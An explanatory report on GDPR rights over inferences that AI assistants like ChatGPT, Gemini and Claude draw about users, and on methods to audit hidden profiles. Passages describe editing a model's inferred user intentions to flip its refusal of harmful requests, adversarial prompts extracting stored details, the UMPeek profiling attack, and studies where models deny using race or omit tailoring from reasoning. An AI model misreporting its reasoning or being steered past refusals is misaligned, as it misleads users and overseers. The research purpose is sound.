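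According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, users can also see what Claude remembers by opening the settings page, which shows it "exactly how Claude sees it", or by asking Claude to write out its memories word for word. The settings page is more reliable, since Claude could misquote its memories.

Users can easily choose the wrong option in Google's download tool. According to Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*, the box marked "Gemini" covers only Gems, the customised versions of the assistant that users create. To get chats, uploads and generated media, users have to tick "My Activity" and then select Gemini Apps within it. Google does not mention the memory summary under either option, so the download may not include it.

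The exported chats can also be hard to follow. Krausality's *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* describes a file of 2,448 entries with nothing to show which belonged to the same conversation. The author tried to group them by time but couldn't, because he had used several tabs and devices at once. In Ruth's case, the hotel, the debt and the sick leave would appear as unrelated entries among thousands, and she would have trouble working out which ones Gemini had processed together.

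### Whether a download tool is enough

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *CRIF* that personal data include information resulting from processing. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) contradicts this by arguing that the right of access covers only what people enter and the accompanying metadata, and excludes anything a company observes or derives. If that were correct, an export of Ruth's chats would be nearly all she could ask for. The paper is more convincing when it points out that most companies answer in JSON, a format designed for software and of little use to an ordinary consumer.

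Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost a long case over its download tool. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy organisation noyb, first tried in 2011 to get all his Facebook data and sued in 2014, according to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025). A Vienna court ordered Meta to give him full access in June 2020. Meta appealed, and the Supreme Court suspended this part of the case while the Court of Justice of the EU dealt with questions from another part. The final judgment came on 26 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court gives one man total access to his Meta data*.

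Meta answered Schrems's latest request, in 2019, by referring him to its online tools. The lower courts found that these tools gave him only the data Meta considered relevant and interesting for users. In *6 Ob 189/24y* (2025), the Austrian Supreme Court held that this was not enough and gave Meta 14 days to supply all his data, along with the purposes of processing it, its recipients and the origin of any data Meta had not collected from him. Meta also had to pay him €500.

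In Schrems's case against Meta, the court left open whether a company can ever satisfy Article 15 of the GDPR by telling people to download their data, so a download that contained everything might be lawful. The court did not need to decide because Meta had not given Schrems a complete list of places to look. To learn why Meta used his data, he would have had to consult its data policy, a page on legal bases and a series of tools that Meta presented only as examples. A provider that sends a user to a settings page, an export and a few help articles, without stating that together they contain all the user's data, is in much the same position as Meta.

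Several of Meta's other arguments could come up again in a dispute about an assistant:

- Meta objected that it had to protect other people's rights. The Austrian Supreme Court replied that a company can raise this about particular items, but a general reference to other people's rights does not justify withholding data it has simply not made available.
- Meta's list of outside companies that had sent it data about Schrems did not show what each had sent. The judges considered this inadequate, because he could not tell whether a transfer was lawful without knowing what was in it.
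- Meta had blocked Schrems for a time from using the "Why am I seeing this ad?" button because he clicked it quickly and repeatedly. The judges held that this did not make his access request excessive.

The judgment also confirms that a person can ask for all their data. A company with a lot of information about someone may ask them to be more specific, but it cannot refuse to answer if they decline.

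The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, and Schrems had not asked for an explanation of how Meta's profiling worked. By the time of the judgment, the litigation had cost more than €200,000 according to noyb, far more than most people could afford.

### Complaints about ChatGPT

Complaining to a regulator is free but can be slow. In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for, among other things, a copy of any personal data it had used to train its models. Dissatisfied with the answer, the person complained to the Dutch regulator in October 2023. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024. Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* explains that this made Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead regulator for cross-border complaints about OpenAI. The Dutch regulator passed the case to the Irish commission in April 2024.

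The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports that the Commission wrote to OpenAI in September 2024, and that three weeks later OpenAI sent the person a copy of the data it held. This was 16 months after the original request, though the GDPR normally allows one month. The person replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied, partly because OpenAI's system did not make their data easy to obtain.

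OpenAI said that it does not link information in its training data to particular people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but could not find every passage that mentioned someone. It had searched for the person's email address and found nothing. This answer may be reasonable for billions of pages of text, but OpenAI could not easily give it for saved memories or an age category, because it has to link those to an account to use them.

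The Data Protection Commission invited the person to object if they were unhappy with the outcome, received no reply and closed the case in May 2025. It made no finding on whether the copy was complete. The person had also asked whether OpenAI made automated decisions about them, but no answer appears in the published record.

Schrems complained about OpenAI as well. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him, and The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for ‘uncorrectable errors’* (2024) reported noyb's claim that OpenAI had also failed to respond adequately to his request for his data. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint reached the Austrian regulator in April 2024. OpenAI sent a fuller answer in June, which noyb still considered incomplete. In July the regulator kept a letter from OpenAI confidential, then confirmed 11 days later that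 it was not confidential. The case moved to Ireland, where a complaint-handling unit took it up in January 2025. It was still pending late that year, about 19 months after noyb filed it.

Łukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, put questions to ChatGPT as well as to OpenAI. In *OpenAI GDPR Complaint*, he describes asking ChatGPT what his gender was and then how it had worked this out. ChatGPT replied that it had analysed photographs and biographical details from several sources. It could have produced this answer without having taken any of those steps, even though the answer resembles the explanation a person would want from an access request.

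These complaints mainly concerned training data or what ChatGPT says about people when asked. None led to a decision on whether OpenAI must give people what ChatGPT infers about them from their own chats. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, also advises companies on AI products before launch, through a voluntary process. Its September 2026 report on that work has separate sections on transparency, the right to object and automated decisions, but none on the right of access.

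### Incomplete answers and requests written with AI

Incomplete answers are common outside AI too. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) examined 121 access requests connected with its cases since 2018, counting no more than two per company. Of these, 16.5% received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% an incomplete one and almost 30% none. noyb published the figures to oppose new limits on access, and it usually brings cases where it suspects a problem, so companies in general probably do better. But unlike most people, noyb has lawyers and often sends several reminders.

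Some people now use an assistant to draft their request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. Its *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), published on 11 November, tells organisations to treat these requests like any others and meet the usual deadline. A request remains valid even if the AI has invented a court case or cited another country's law, as long as it is clear that the person wants their own data.

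The guidance also lets organisations ask for clarification if a request is unclear, including when it is large and vague, and requires them to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search. The ICO warns that requests written with AI may be too broad or focus on information of limited value, such as metadata.

If Ruth lived in the UK and asked ChatGPT to write her request, it might produce three pages demanding every inference, score and log entry, and OpenAI could reasonably ask what she meant. She would do better to name the kinds of record she knows assistants keep, such as memories, summaries, age and advertising categories and any scores attached to them, and then ask for any other conclusions about her. OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss a "low income" score as metadata of limited value if she had asked for it by name.

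## What happens when a user corrects or deletes an inference

Suppose OpenAI's reply to Ruth's access request includes the saved memory "User has money problems". She can then invoke the GDPR's rights to correction (Article 16), deletion (Article 17) and objection (Article 21). The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on profiling confirm that correction and deletion apply to a profile as well as to the data behind it.

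### When a guess is inaccurate

"User has money problems" is a statement of fact, and it is false if the debt belonged to the previous tenant and Ruth is comfortably off. A score is harder to dispute. Suppose 70 out of every 100 users who write messages like hers have low incomes, so a provider gives her a 70% chance of having a low income. Her payslip would show that she is one of the other 30, but it would not show that the 70% was wrong.

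According to *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* from the ICO, the UK regulator, a prediction is not inaccurate if the organisation intends it as a score rather than a statement of fact, so the right to correction does not apply. The Working Party gave a similar example of a doctor's computer system that places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The profile may be statistically correct even if the patient never becomes ill.

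A score can still depend on a false fact. If Ruth's score would have been 30% without the debt collector's letter, the provider has counted somebody else's debt against her. The Working Party expected the right to correction to cover a category based on incorrect information, so she could ask the provider to disregard the letter and recalculate the score.

The ICO's distinction would also be easy to exploit. A provider could change "has money problems" to "may have money problems" and claim it had only made a prediction, although the assistant might suggest hostels either way. The GDPR's accuracy principle, in Article 5, requires controllers to judge accuracy by the purpose of the processing, so how the provider uses a guess should matter more than how the guess is worded. OpenAI's age predictor may produce a probability, but ChatGPT then treats the account as belonging to a minor or an adult.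 If it treats a 43-year-old woman as under 18, that classification is wrong, however reasonable the probability was.

Article 16 also lets people complete their data with a statement of their own. The heart patient could add the result of a more advanced test, which helps if a doctor reads both entries. With an AI assistant, the effect depends on which software reads the file. A language model that receives "User has money problems" followed by "User says the debt was a previous tenant's" can take both into account. An advertising system that reads only a "low income" label would be unaffected by the statement.

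Adding a statement is therefore enough for an entry that is true but misleading, such as "User wrote to a debt collector", as long as the model receives the entry and the statement together. Ruth should ask the provider to replace a false sentence and to recalculate a false label. While the provider checks her claim, Article 18 generally lets her demand that it store the disputed data without using them.

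### Which inferences people want to change

People also object to inferences that are correct. Monteiro and colleagues tested the Reflective Layer, their tool for inferring traits from ChatGPT histories, with 18 participants. Each participant rated their comfort with about 12 inferences. They chose half of these themselves, and the tool chose the rest because it had scored them as especially sensitive. Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5 across all 215 inferences. Afterwards, participants rated their interest at 4.33 on average and how upset they felt at 1.67. But 14 of the 18 rated their comfort with at least one inference at 1 or 2.

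Twenty-two inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted a job description into ChatGPT, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. In another, the tool treated a single request as a habit. The participant wanted to be able to reply, "you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Ruth's letter about the previous tenant's debt could lead to the same kind of mistake.

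Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable, including some about gender identity or unpublished research. The right to correction does not apply to these because they contain no error, so they would have required erasure or limits on their use. Correction would have applied to at most 22 of these 37 inferences.

Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. Fifteen participants raised concerns about how the system could have known something. Seeing the messages an inference was based on helped them decide whether to correct it or restrict its use.

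Comfort also depended on who would use an inference and why. Average comfort was 3.75 for ChatGPT's provider using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the study cannot show which mattered more. Some participants wanted inferences to expire once a chat or task ended. The sample was small and American, and most participants knew a lot about AI, so other users might react differently.

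### Objecting to the profiling itself

Besides asking the provider to erase a record, Ruth can try to stop the profiling that produced it by objecting. She would have to give reasons relating to her own situation. The provider must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, and it may also have to erase the data. If the provider uses the profile for direct marketing, she needs no reason, and it cannot weigh its own interests against hers. She could therefore let an assistant use a note about her budget in its answers but forbid the provider to use the note for marketing.

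The general right to object applies only if the provider relies on its legitimate interests or on a task in the public interest. If it relies on consent, as Google does for Gemini's memory in the EU, Ruth can withdraw her consent instead. If it claims that it needs the profile to fulfil its contract with her, she can neither object nor withdraw consent, but she can dispute the claim. The Working Party interpreted contractual necessity narrowly. An online shop needs a customer's address to deliver her order but does not need a profile of her tastes, even if its terms mention profiling. The provider of an assistant sold as personalised has a better argument than the shop, but that argument would not easily extend to advertising.

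Objections to future inferences are also awkward to carry out. To avoid inferring again that Ruth is poor, the provider would have to keep an instruction such as "do not infer financial difficulty", which would hint at the inference she wanted removed. An instruction to make no inferences about her finances would reveal less.

### noyb's accuracy complaints against OpenAI

noyb's two complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy concern false statements about people, and neither has produced a decision. The first is Max Schrems's complaint of April 2024 about his date of birth. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reported noyb's account that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because correction was not possible. CPO Magazine's *Austrian GDPR Complaint Claims OpenAI Refuses to Correct Potentially Libelous ChatGPT Hallucinations* adds noyb's claim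 that OpenAI would only try to filter or block requests linked to a person's name. A block could hide the wrong date, but it could also prevent ChatGPT from giving accurate information about him, and the model would stay the same.

The Austrian regulator attempted a settlement before the case moved to Ireland. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending in autumn 2026, two years and five months after noyb filed it.

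The second complaint, from March 2025, concerned a much more serious error. ChatGPT had claimed that a Norwegian man murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The invented story included his full name and details that resembled his real life. When he complained, OpenAI sent him a template answer, according to noyb (2025). noyb saw OpenAI's warning that output "may not always be accurate" as an admission that ChatGPT could not comply with the accuracy principle. The ICO's exception for prediction scores would be a poor fit here, even though a provider might compare such a warning to it, because ChatGPT had presented the murders as fact.

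By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a model that could search the web. noyb accepted that this might make the false story less likely to reappear, but pointed out that the old conversation remained. It asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to eliminate inaccurate results. Ireland's regulator now leads this case too, and it was still pending in November 2026.

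The regulator may first have to decide whether the GDPR applies to an invented statement. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A saved memory such as "User has money problems" is an easier case, because OpenAI stores it under a person's account as information about them. OpenAI can also find and change the memory, so it could hardly claim that correction is impossible.

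An objection to training had a more concrete result in the complaint that Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed in May 2025. According to the Commission, OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content associated with their account. The filtering would not remove a passage that describes Ruth's debts without a verified identifier, such as her email address, and neither promise changes models OpenAI has already trained.

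### Following one deletion through ChatGPT

Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT for the letter to the debt collector, and it saves the memory "User has money problems". If she later deletes the memory, ChatGPT can no longer use it to personalise its answers. But the letter is still in her chat history, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. If ChatGPT can refer to past chats, it can read the letter again and add her debts to its summary of her.

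She might then find the debts in the summary and select "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this reduces future references to the information but does not delete the source. This leaves unclear whether the information can still affect an answer without appearing in it. If it can, the option would remove the most obvious sign that ChatGPT still treats her as poor.

A stronger option, "Delete and turn off memory", removes the information shown in the summary but leaves her chats. If she turns memory on again in January, ChatGPT may create new memories from the same letter. Deleting only the chat could leave the separate memory in place, so she would have to delete both, along with every other copy, including any in archived chats and uploaded files. If the debt collector also emailed her, she would have to disconnect Gmail or delete the email. Disconnecting Gmail would not affect chats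 that had already used the email.

Even if she does all this, ChatGPT can draw the same conclusion from her next message if, for instance, she mentions again that she doesn't get paid until Friday. If memory is on, it may save the inference again. A temporary chat would not create new memories, and she can choose at the start to stop it from using existing ones. But the model could still make the inference while answering, and if she saves the chat, ChatGPT may use it for personalisation later.

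In the experiment on Google's Ad Settings, deleting a dating interest reduced dating ads. The researchers did not test whether the interest would return after further visits to dating sites, so the experiment does not show whether such deletions last.

### How long copies last

Deleting something in the settings starts a process that can take weeks. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and the help pages of Google and Anthropic describe these limits:

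| What the user does | What the provider removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | The memory | The original chat, and logs of the memory for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat in ChatGPT | The chat, from view immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Separate memories, copies no longer linked to the account, and data OpenAI needs for security or legal reasons |
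| Turns off ChatGPT's use of chat history | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and saved memories |
| Deletes Gemini activity | Chats stored with the account | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |
| Deletes a conversation in Claude | The conversation, from view immediately and from Anthropic's systems within 30 days | Data Anthropic needs to enforce its policies or comply with the law |

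Google also keeps new chats for up to 72 hours when Gemini's activity setting is off. The three-year limit for reviewed chats is the longest in the table. Notebookcheck explains that Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, so deleting them from the account doesn't affect the reviewed copies. But a letter to a debt collector normally contains a name and address. If these are still in the text, the copy could identify Ruth without her account.

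The ICO says training data can still be personal after an organisation has removed names and contact details. If someone provides information that lets the organisation find their data, it has to act on their request to correct or delete the data. It does not have to delete models trained on the data unless they contain the data or someone could infer the data from them. In those cases, correcting or erasing the data may require retraining the model.

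Claude users can reset the assistant's whole memory. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, which describes an earlier version of the feature, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude then starts "from scratch". Users can also open an incognito chat, which Anthropic does not save to their chat history and Claude does not search later. On business accounts, however, the employer's data exports include these chats.

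### Changing a run-time belief

Deleting records cannot remove an inference that the model makes again for each answer. Researchers have tried to change such inferences directly by altering the model's activations, and the TalkTuner dashboard lets users do this. When a user clicks an arrow beside "male", the dashboard sets the chatbot's estimate to 100% and the chatbot rewrites its answer. The opposite arrow sets the estimate to 0%.

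To make the change, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, add a list of numbers to the activations in ten of the model's layers:

new activations = x + N · v

Here x is the original list of activations, v is a direction associated with the trait, and N is the strength of the change, which the researchers set to 8. They took v from the weights of a probe. Probes trained on activations at the end of users' ordinary requests were slightly less accurate at reading traits than the most accurate set, but directions taken from them changed answers more reliably.

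Chen and colleagues tested this second set on 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, once for each of two contrasting users, such as a woman and a man. GPT-4 then had to work out which answer was meant for which user. It was right every time for age and education, 97% of the time for socioeconomic status and 93% of the time (28 of 30) for gender. Guessing would have produced about 15 correct answers per trait.

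These results show that editing a belief can change a chatbot's advice, but the test favoured the method because Chen and colleagues chose questions whose answers might depend on the trait and compared opposite groups, such as older adults and adolescents. They did not measure whether an edit also had unintended effects. In their example about flights to Hawaii, setting the user's socioeconomic status to low changed what the chatbot presented as fact. It stated that no direct flights were available, rather than just leaving them out.

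Holmov and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B, Belief Self-Distillation moved the target trait 78% of the time, but also changed the model's answers about the 12 other traits 37% of the time on average. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a model that raises its estimate of Ruth's income might also revise its guess about her education. But when she corrects one trait, the model could also replace an accurate belief about another with a false one.

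The method was also less impressive on the other two models. On Qwen3-8B, random changes of the same size moved the target trait 27% of the time, and the method moved it only about twice as often.

A provider would have a security reason not to let users edit every inference. Holmov and colleagues found that changing a model's belief about a user's intentions could change whether it refused the same harmful request. Someone who wanted help with an attack could edit that belief to make their intentions seem good. A provider might therefore let Ruth edit her inferred income but not her inferred intentions. The provider would also have to store her income edit and apply it to each answer, so correcting a run-time belief would create a permanent record about her income.

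### What a correction can cost

Correcting a false inference often means giving the provider true information. An adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager may have to show an outside company her face or identity document. To disprove a "low income" label, Ruth might have to supply a payslip, which would reveal her employer and exact salary to a company that had only roughly guessed her income. Explaining the debt collector's letter would mean telling the provider that the previous tenant owed money, and explaining her sick leave would mean describing her cold, which is health data.

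Sometimes people must supply more data before the provider can find what they want corrected. In one of the ICO's examples, a shop can identify a customer's records in its training data only if the customer provides a list of recent purchases.

The provider can also benefit from the correction. A user who replaces "low income" with "high income" may become more attractive to advertisers. If she types her explanation into an ordinary ChatGPT chat, OpenAI may use it to train future models unless she has turned that setting off. The GDPR lets her ask the provider to erase an unfounded label instead of correcting it, so she does not always have to disclose her real income. Erasure would reveal less than a payslip, but the model could infer her income again.

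## How to test whether a disclosed profile is complete

If Ruth's access request returns only the saved memory "prefers hotels near stations" but the assistant keeps suggesting hostels, she could ask it what else it has concluded about her. Researchers could compare the answers that many similar accounts receive, or try to work out a hidden profile from the assistant's choices. A regulator could demand the provider's records. Any of these checks might suggest something is missing from what Ruth received, but they differ greatly in what they can prove.

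### Asking the assistant

If Ruth asks the assistant what it has concluded about her, it may reply that she seems short of money. That reply could come from a stored note, an old chat the software has just retrieved, or a guess the model made only because she asked. A guess would show what the model can infer, but not that the provider had left a record out of her file.

Models readily guess details about people. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked for personalised texts such as a dating profile, a gift idea and a description of the person's flat. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked 143,616 claims in these texts. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims were stereotypes or inventions unsupported by the three facts. The rate was 27% for concrete tasks such as choosing a gift and 59% for imaginative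 ones such as describing the flat. Ruth's question requires less invention than describing a stranger's home, so the rate might be lower for her.

Ruth could ask the assistant to separate what she told it from what it guessed, but this helps only a little. When Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the study, reviewed its own claims, it classed 13% as unsupported, while the judge classed 49% as unsupported. A model's review did rank its own claims moderately well, so Ruth could use that review as a rough filter.

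Yes-or-no questions can mislead too. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI browser extensions by posing as a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding. They revealed these traits through searches and web pages, then asked the extensions about each one. In a control run, they asked the same questions without revealing anything first, and two extensions, Sider and Monica, still answered yes about the user's age and interests. Ruth could run a similar control by asking "Am I short of money?" from a new account. If that account also gets a yes, the yes on her own account is very weak evidence that the assistant has inferred this about her.

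A more reliable method is to plant facts that a model could hardly guess. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika this way in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with unusual personal details, had them mention the details in chats, and later questioned the assistants. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% fewer details than the assistants had retained. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five assistants still disclosed some details.

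This is close to a direct test of whether a settings page is complete, and the pages did badly. But Jarin and colleagues count chat history as part of an assistant's memory, so some of the gap may be details the assistants could look up in old chats. Google has also since started offering a memory summary for Gemini. The larger difficulty for Ruth is that the invented users had stated the planted details. She could mention a debt to a collector with a made-up name and see whether the name comes back. She can't do the same with the inference "has money problems", because a model could guess something so common.

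The wording of a question also affects the answer. Jarin and colleagues found that adversarial prompts could draw out details about health and harmful preferences that direct questions missed. If Ruth asks an assistant what other information it has about her and the answer is "none", a differently worded question may still reveal more.

### Asking for the reason behind an answer

Ruth might instead ask whether the assistant suggested hostels because it thinks she is poor. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models, all now outdated, a similar question. They asked for university or neighbourhood recommendations in messages that stated or hinted at the user's race, then asked whether race had influenced the answers.

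Every model recommended places with more people of the user's race to Black, Hispanic and Asian users than to users who gave no sign of race, even when the model denied that race had played a part. For example, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied using race to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the user gave no sign of race. Admissions were somewhat more informative than denials, because the difference was much larger when a model admitted using race.

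Newer models also seem to have little special knowledge of their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.24 when the models could read the exact test questions, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

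Blandfort and Pawar did not test personalisation, so their result applies only indirectly to the hostels. It suggests that if Ruth asks why the assistant chose them, she may get a sensible account of how assistants choose hotels in general. That account might happen to be true of her case, but she would have no way to tell.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, might seem a better record because the model writes it before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models whose weights anyone can download.

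Each model received a task and a cue about the user's preferences, such as political views or a taste for sceptical advice. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others required the model to infer it from material such as emails or a browser history. The cue arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, as an old chat might when an assistant searches for it. A judge model then checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

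Gema and colleagues combine the two results in one formula:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If 50% of answers follow the user's preference and the trace records that decision for 40% of them, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference with no record of the decision.

For all 15 models, traces recorded the decision least often when the cue came through a tool and the model had to infer the preference. Ruth's old letter to the debt collector would be such a cue, because it never states that she is poor and the assistant's software may fetch it with a search. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message.

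Telling the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the traces became less complete for cues in the user's message.

A trace that reads "she seems short of money, so suggest hostels" would still be useful evidence that the model made the inference. If the trace has no such remark, Ruth can't conclude that the model didn't infer this. The study used full traces from open models, while users of a commercial assistant may see only a summary, which could leave out more.

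### Comparing matched accounts

Experiments can test a disclosed profile without relying on the model's account of itself. The AdFisher study showed that Google's ads could change with browsing while the settings page stayed the same. A similar experiment could test whether an assistant's responses change while its disclosed profile stays the same.

Suppose researchers open 200 new accounts and assign them at random to two groups. For a week, 100 accounts ask for help with debts, including letters to collectors, and the other 100 ask for help with gardening. Every account then opens a new chat and asks for a hotel near the same station. The assistant suggests a budget hotel to 50 of the accounts with debt chats and 30 of the others. The saved memories on the settings page are identical in both groups. (These numbers are invented.)

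Over both groups, 80 of the 200 accounts, or 40%, got a budget hotel. A standard test divides the difference between the groups by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.40 × 0.60 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.20 / 0.069 ≈ 2.9

A z of 2.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, well below the usual 5% threshold. The researchers would need to choose the hotel question in advance. If they had tried 20 questions and reported the best result, a common correction would require a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which this result would not meet.

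The result would be good evidence that debt chats affect hotel suggestions, and the memory page would be opaque in the same sense as Ad Settings. But the result would be weaker evidence of hidden records than the ad experiment was. For browsing to change the ads, Google or an advertiser must have kept some record of the visits, which the page omitted. An assistant's provider openly keeps the old chats, and users can read them. The model may have reread a debt letter when the user asked about hotels, inferred that money was tight and suggested somewhere cheap. In that case, the memory page could list every memory the provider had saved, and the debt chats would still affect the suggestions.

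The experiment is also little help in explaining the result for any one account. In the debt group, 50 accounts got a budget hotel, but about 30 of them would probably have got one anyway. If Ruth gets a hostel, she still can't tell whether her debts were the reason.

### Separating stored traits from reread chats

Researchers can narrow down the cause by repeating the experiment with some of the assistant's sources removed:

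| Change before the hotel question | If the difference disappears | If the difference remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the use of past chats but keep saved memories | The assistant probably used the old chats or a summary of them | A record outside the chat history is likely |
| Delete the debt chats but leave memory on | The assistant probably needed the chats, or the provider removed a summary along with them | Something derived from the chats may have survived, or the deletion may be incomplete |
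| Delete all chats and memories, then wait until the provider's deletion period has passed | There is no evidence of a surviving record | The provider has probably kept something that users cannot see |

One switch may control both the search of old chats and a hidden summary, so if the first change makes the difference disappear, researchers still don't know which of the two caused it. They could also paste the debt chats into a new account's hotel chat with memory turned off. If the assistant then suggests more budget hotels, the text alone is enough to produce the effect, and a stored trait isn't needed to explain it.

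The last row of the table offers the strongest evidence of a hidden record, but only if the difference remains. A difference that seems to disappear may only have become too small to detect. If deleting the debt chats reduced the figures to 40% and 30%, half of the original difference would remain, but it would no longer be statistically significant (z of about 1.5, p-value of about 0.14).

Researchers also need to know that the content of a memory changed the answer, not just the presence of extra text. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) compared which sources six models chose when given a relevant memory, an irrelevant "placebo" memory or no memory. The placebo had no detectable effect. A memory that the user preferred a certain news outlet made that outlet 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. *APeB* (2026), a test of how well AI agents predict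 purchases, used another person's history of the same length as its control. The user's own history improved predictions substantially, while the other person's was hardly better than no history.

The same experiment on news sources also shows that a test of outputs can miss a stored trait. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the sources to the right, but a memory that the user was a Democrat had no clear effect. The models' sources already leaned left without any memory, which may have limited any further shift. A researcher who looked only at the sources might have wrongly concluded that the system had no record of the Democrat's politics.

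Averages can also hide effects. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X, each controlled by an AI agent playing one of 14 characters. Agents playing the same character followed the same instructions, but some accounts displayed a different age, gender or location. This separates the platform's response to a stated trait from its response to behaviour. Averaged over all the characters, changing a trait mostly made no detectable difference. But for individual characters, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce. A debt record might likewise affect the hotels an assistant suggests to a student but not those it suggests to a business traveller.

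Small experiments cannot support such conclusions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) looked for political differences in ChatGPT's answers using three accounts, two with memory on and one with it off. With one account per condition, a difference in answers could come from memory or from anything else that varied between the accounts.

Tests with real people produce more realistic chats but are harder to control. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) asked participants to put each question to a chatbot in a new session, but 13% of the shared chats that the researchers could check contained earlier conversation. For their simulated users, the researchers used real chat histories from a public collection, which is a reasonable compromise between scripted accounts and volunteers.

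Researchers must also decide what to count. A test that counts only budget hotels would miss an assistant that offered Ruth the same hotels as everyone else but left out the refund terms because it inferred that she wanted a short answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) places cues about a user in saved memory, later asks unrelated questions, and measures what the answers omit and whether the model discloses the omission.

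### Reconstructing a hidden profile

Matched accounts can show that chats about debt affect hotel suggestions, but researchers must first think to test for that link. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called UMPeek, which instead starts from an agent's choices and tries to recover the information about the user that explains them.

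Li and colleagues present UMPeek as an attack. They imagine an outsider, such as a travel company, that deals with a person's AI agent and wants to learn about the person. The outsider can't see the agent's memory or ask about it, and may only make ordinary requests. An auditor could use the same method, which works as follows:

1. UMPeek makes a request that leaves something open, such as a restaurant booking that does not mention diet. If the agent picks vegetarian restaurants, UMPeek forms the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian.
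2. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs.
3. It changes the task, for instance to arranging catering, and again leaves diet open. Vegetarian catering supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy menu contradicts it. If the request itself had demanded meat, the agent's choice would count for nothing.
4. It picks further requests that could separate the remaining explanations. It accepts a hypothesis only if a visible choice supports it and none contradicts it. A hypothesis based on a recommendation also needs support from a later request.

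In Ruth's case, after the hostel suggestions, an auditor could ask the agent for a restaurant, a flight and a birthday present without mentioning a price. If the agent chose something cheap each time, the auditor would conclude that the agent had information about a tight budget.

Li and colleagues score UMPeek with F1, which here compares the recovered claims with a reference list of what the agent knew:

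F1 = 2 × matches / (claims on the reference list + claims recovered)

If the list has four claims and UMPeek recovers five, three of them correct, the score is 6 / 9, or about 0.67. In tests on four collections of tasks and three memory systems, UMPeek averaged 0.619 with up to 16 follow-up requests. The best of seven older methods scored 0.100.

UMPeek succeeded mostly because it chose each request based on earlier answers. On a smaller, balanced set of tests, it scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about the same number of requests scored 0.281. The agent's first reply alone yielded almost nothing.

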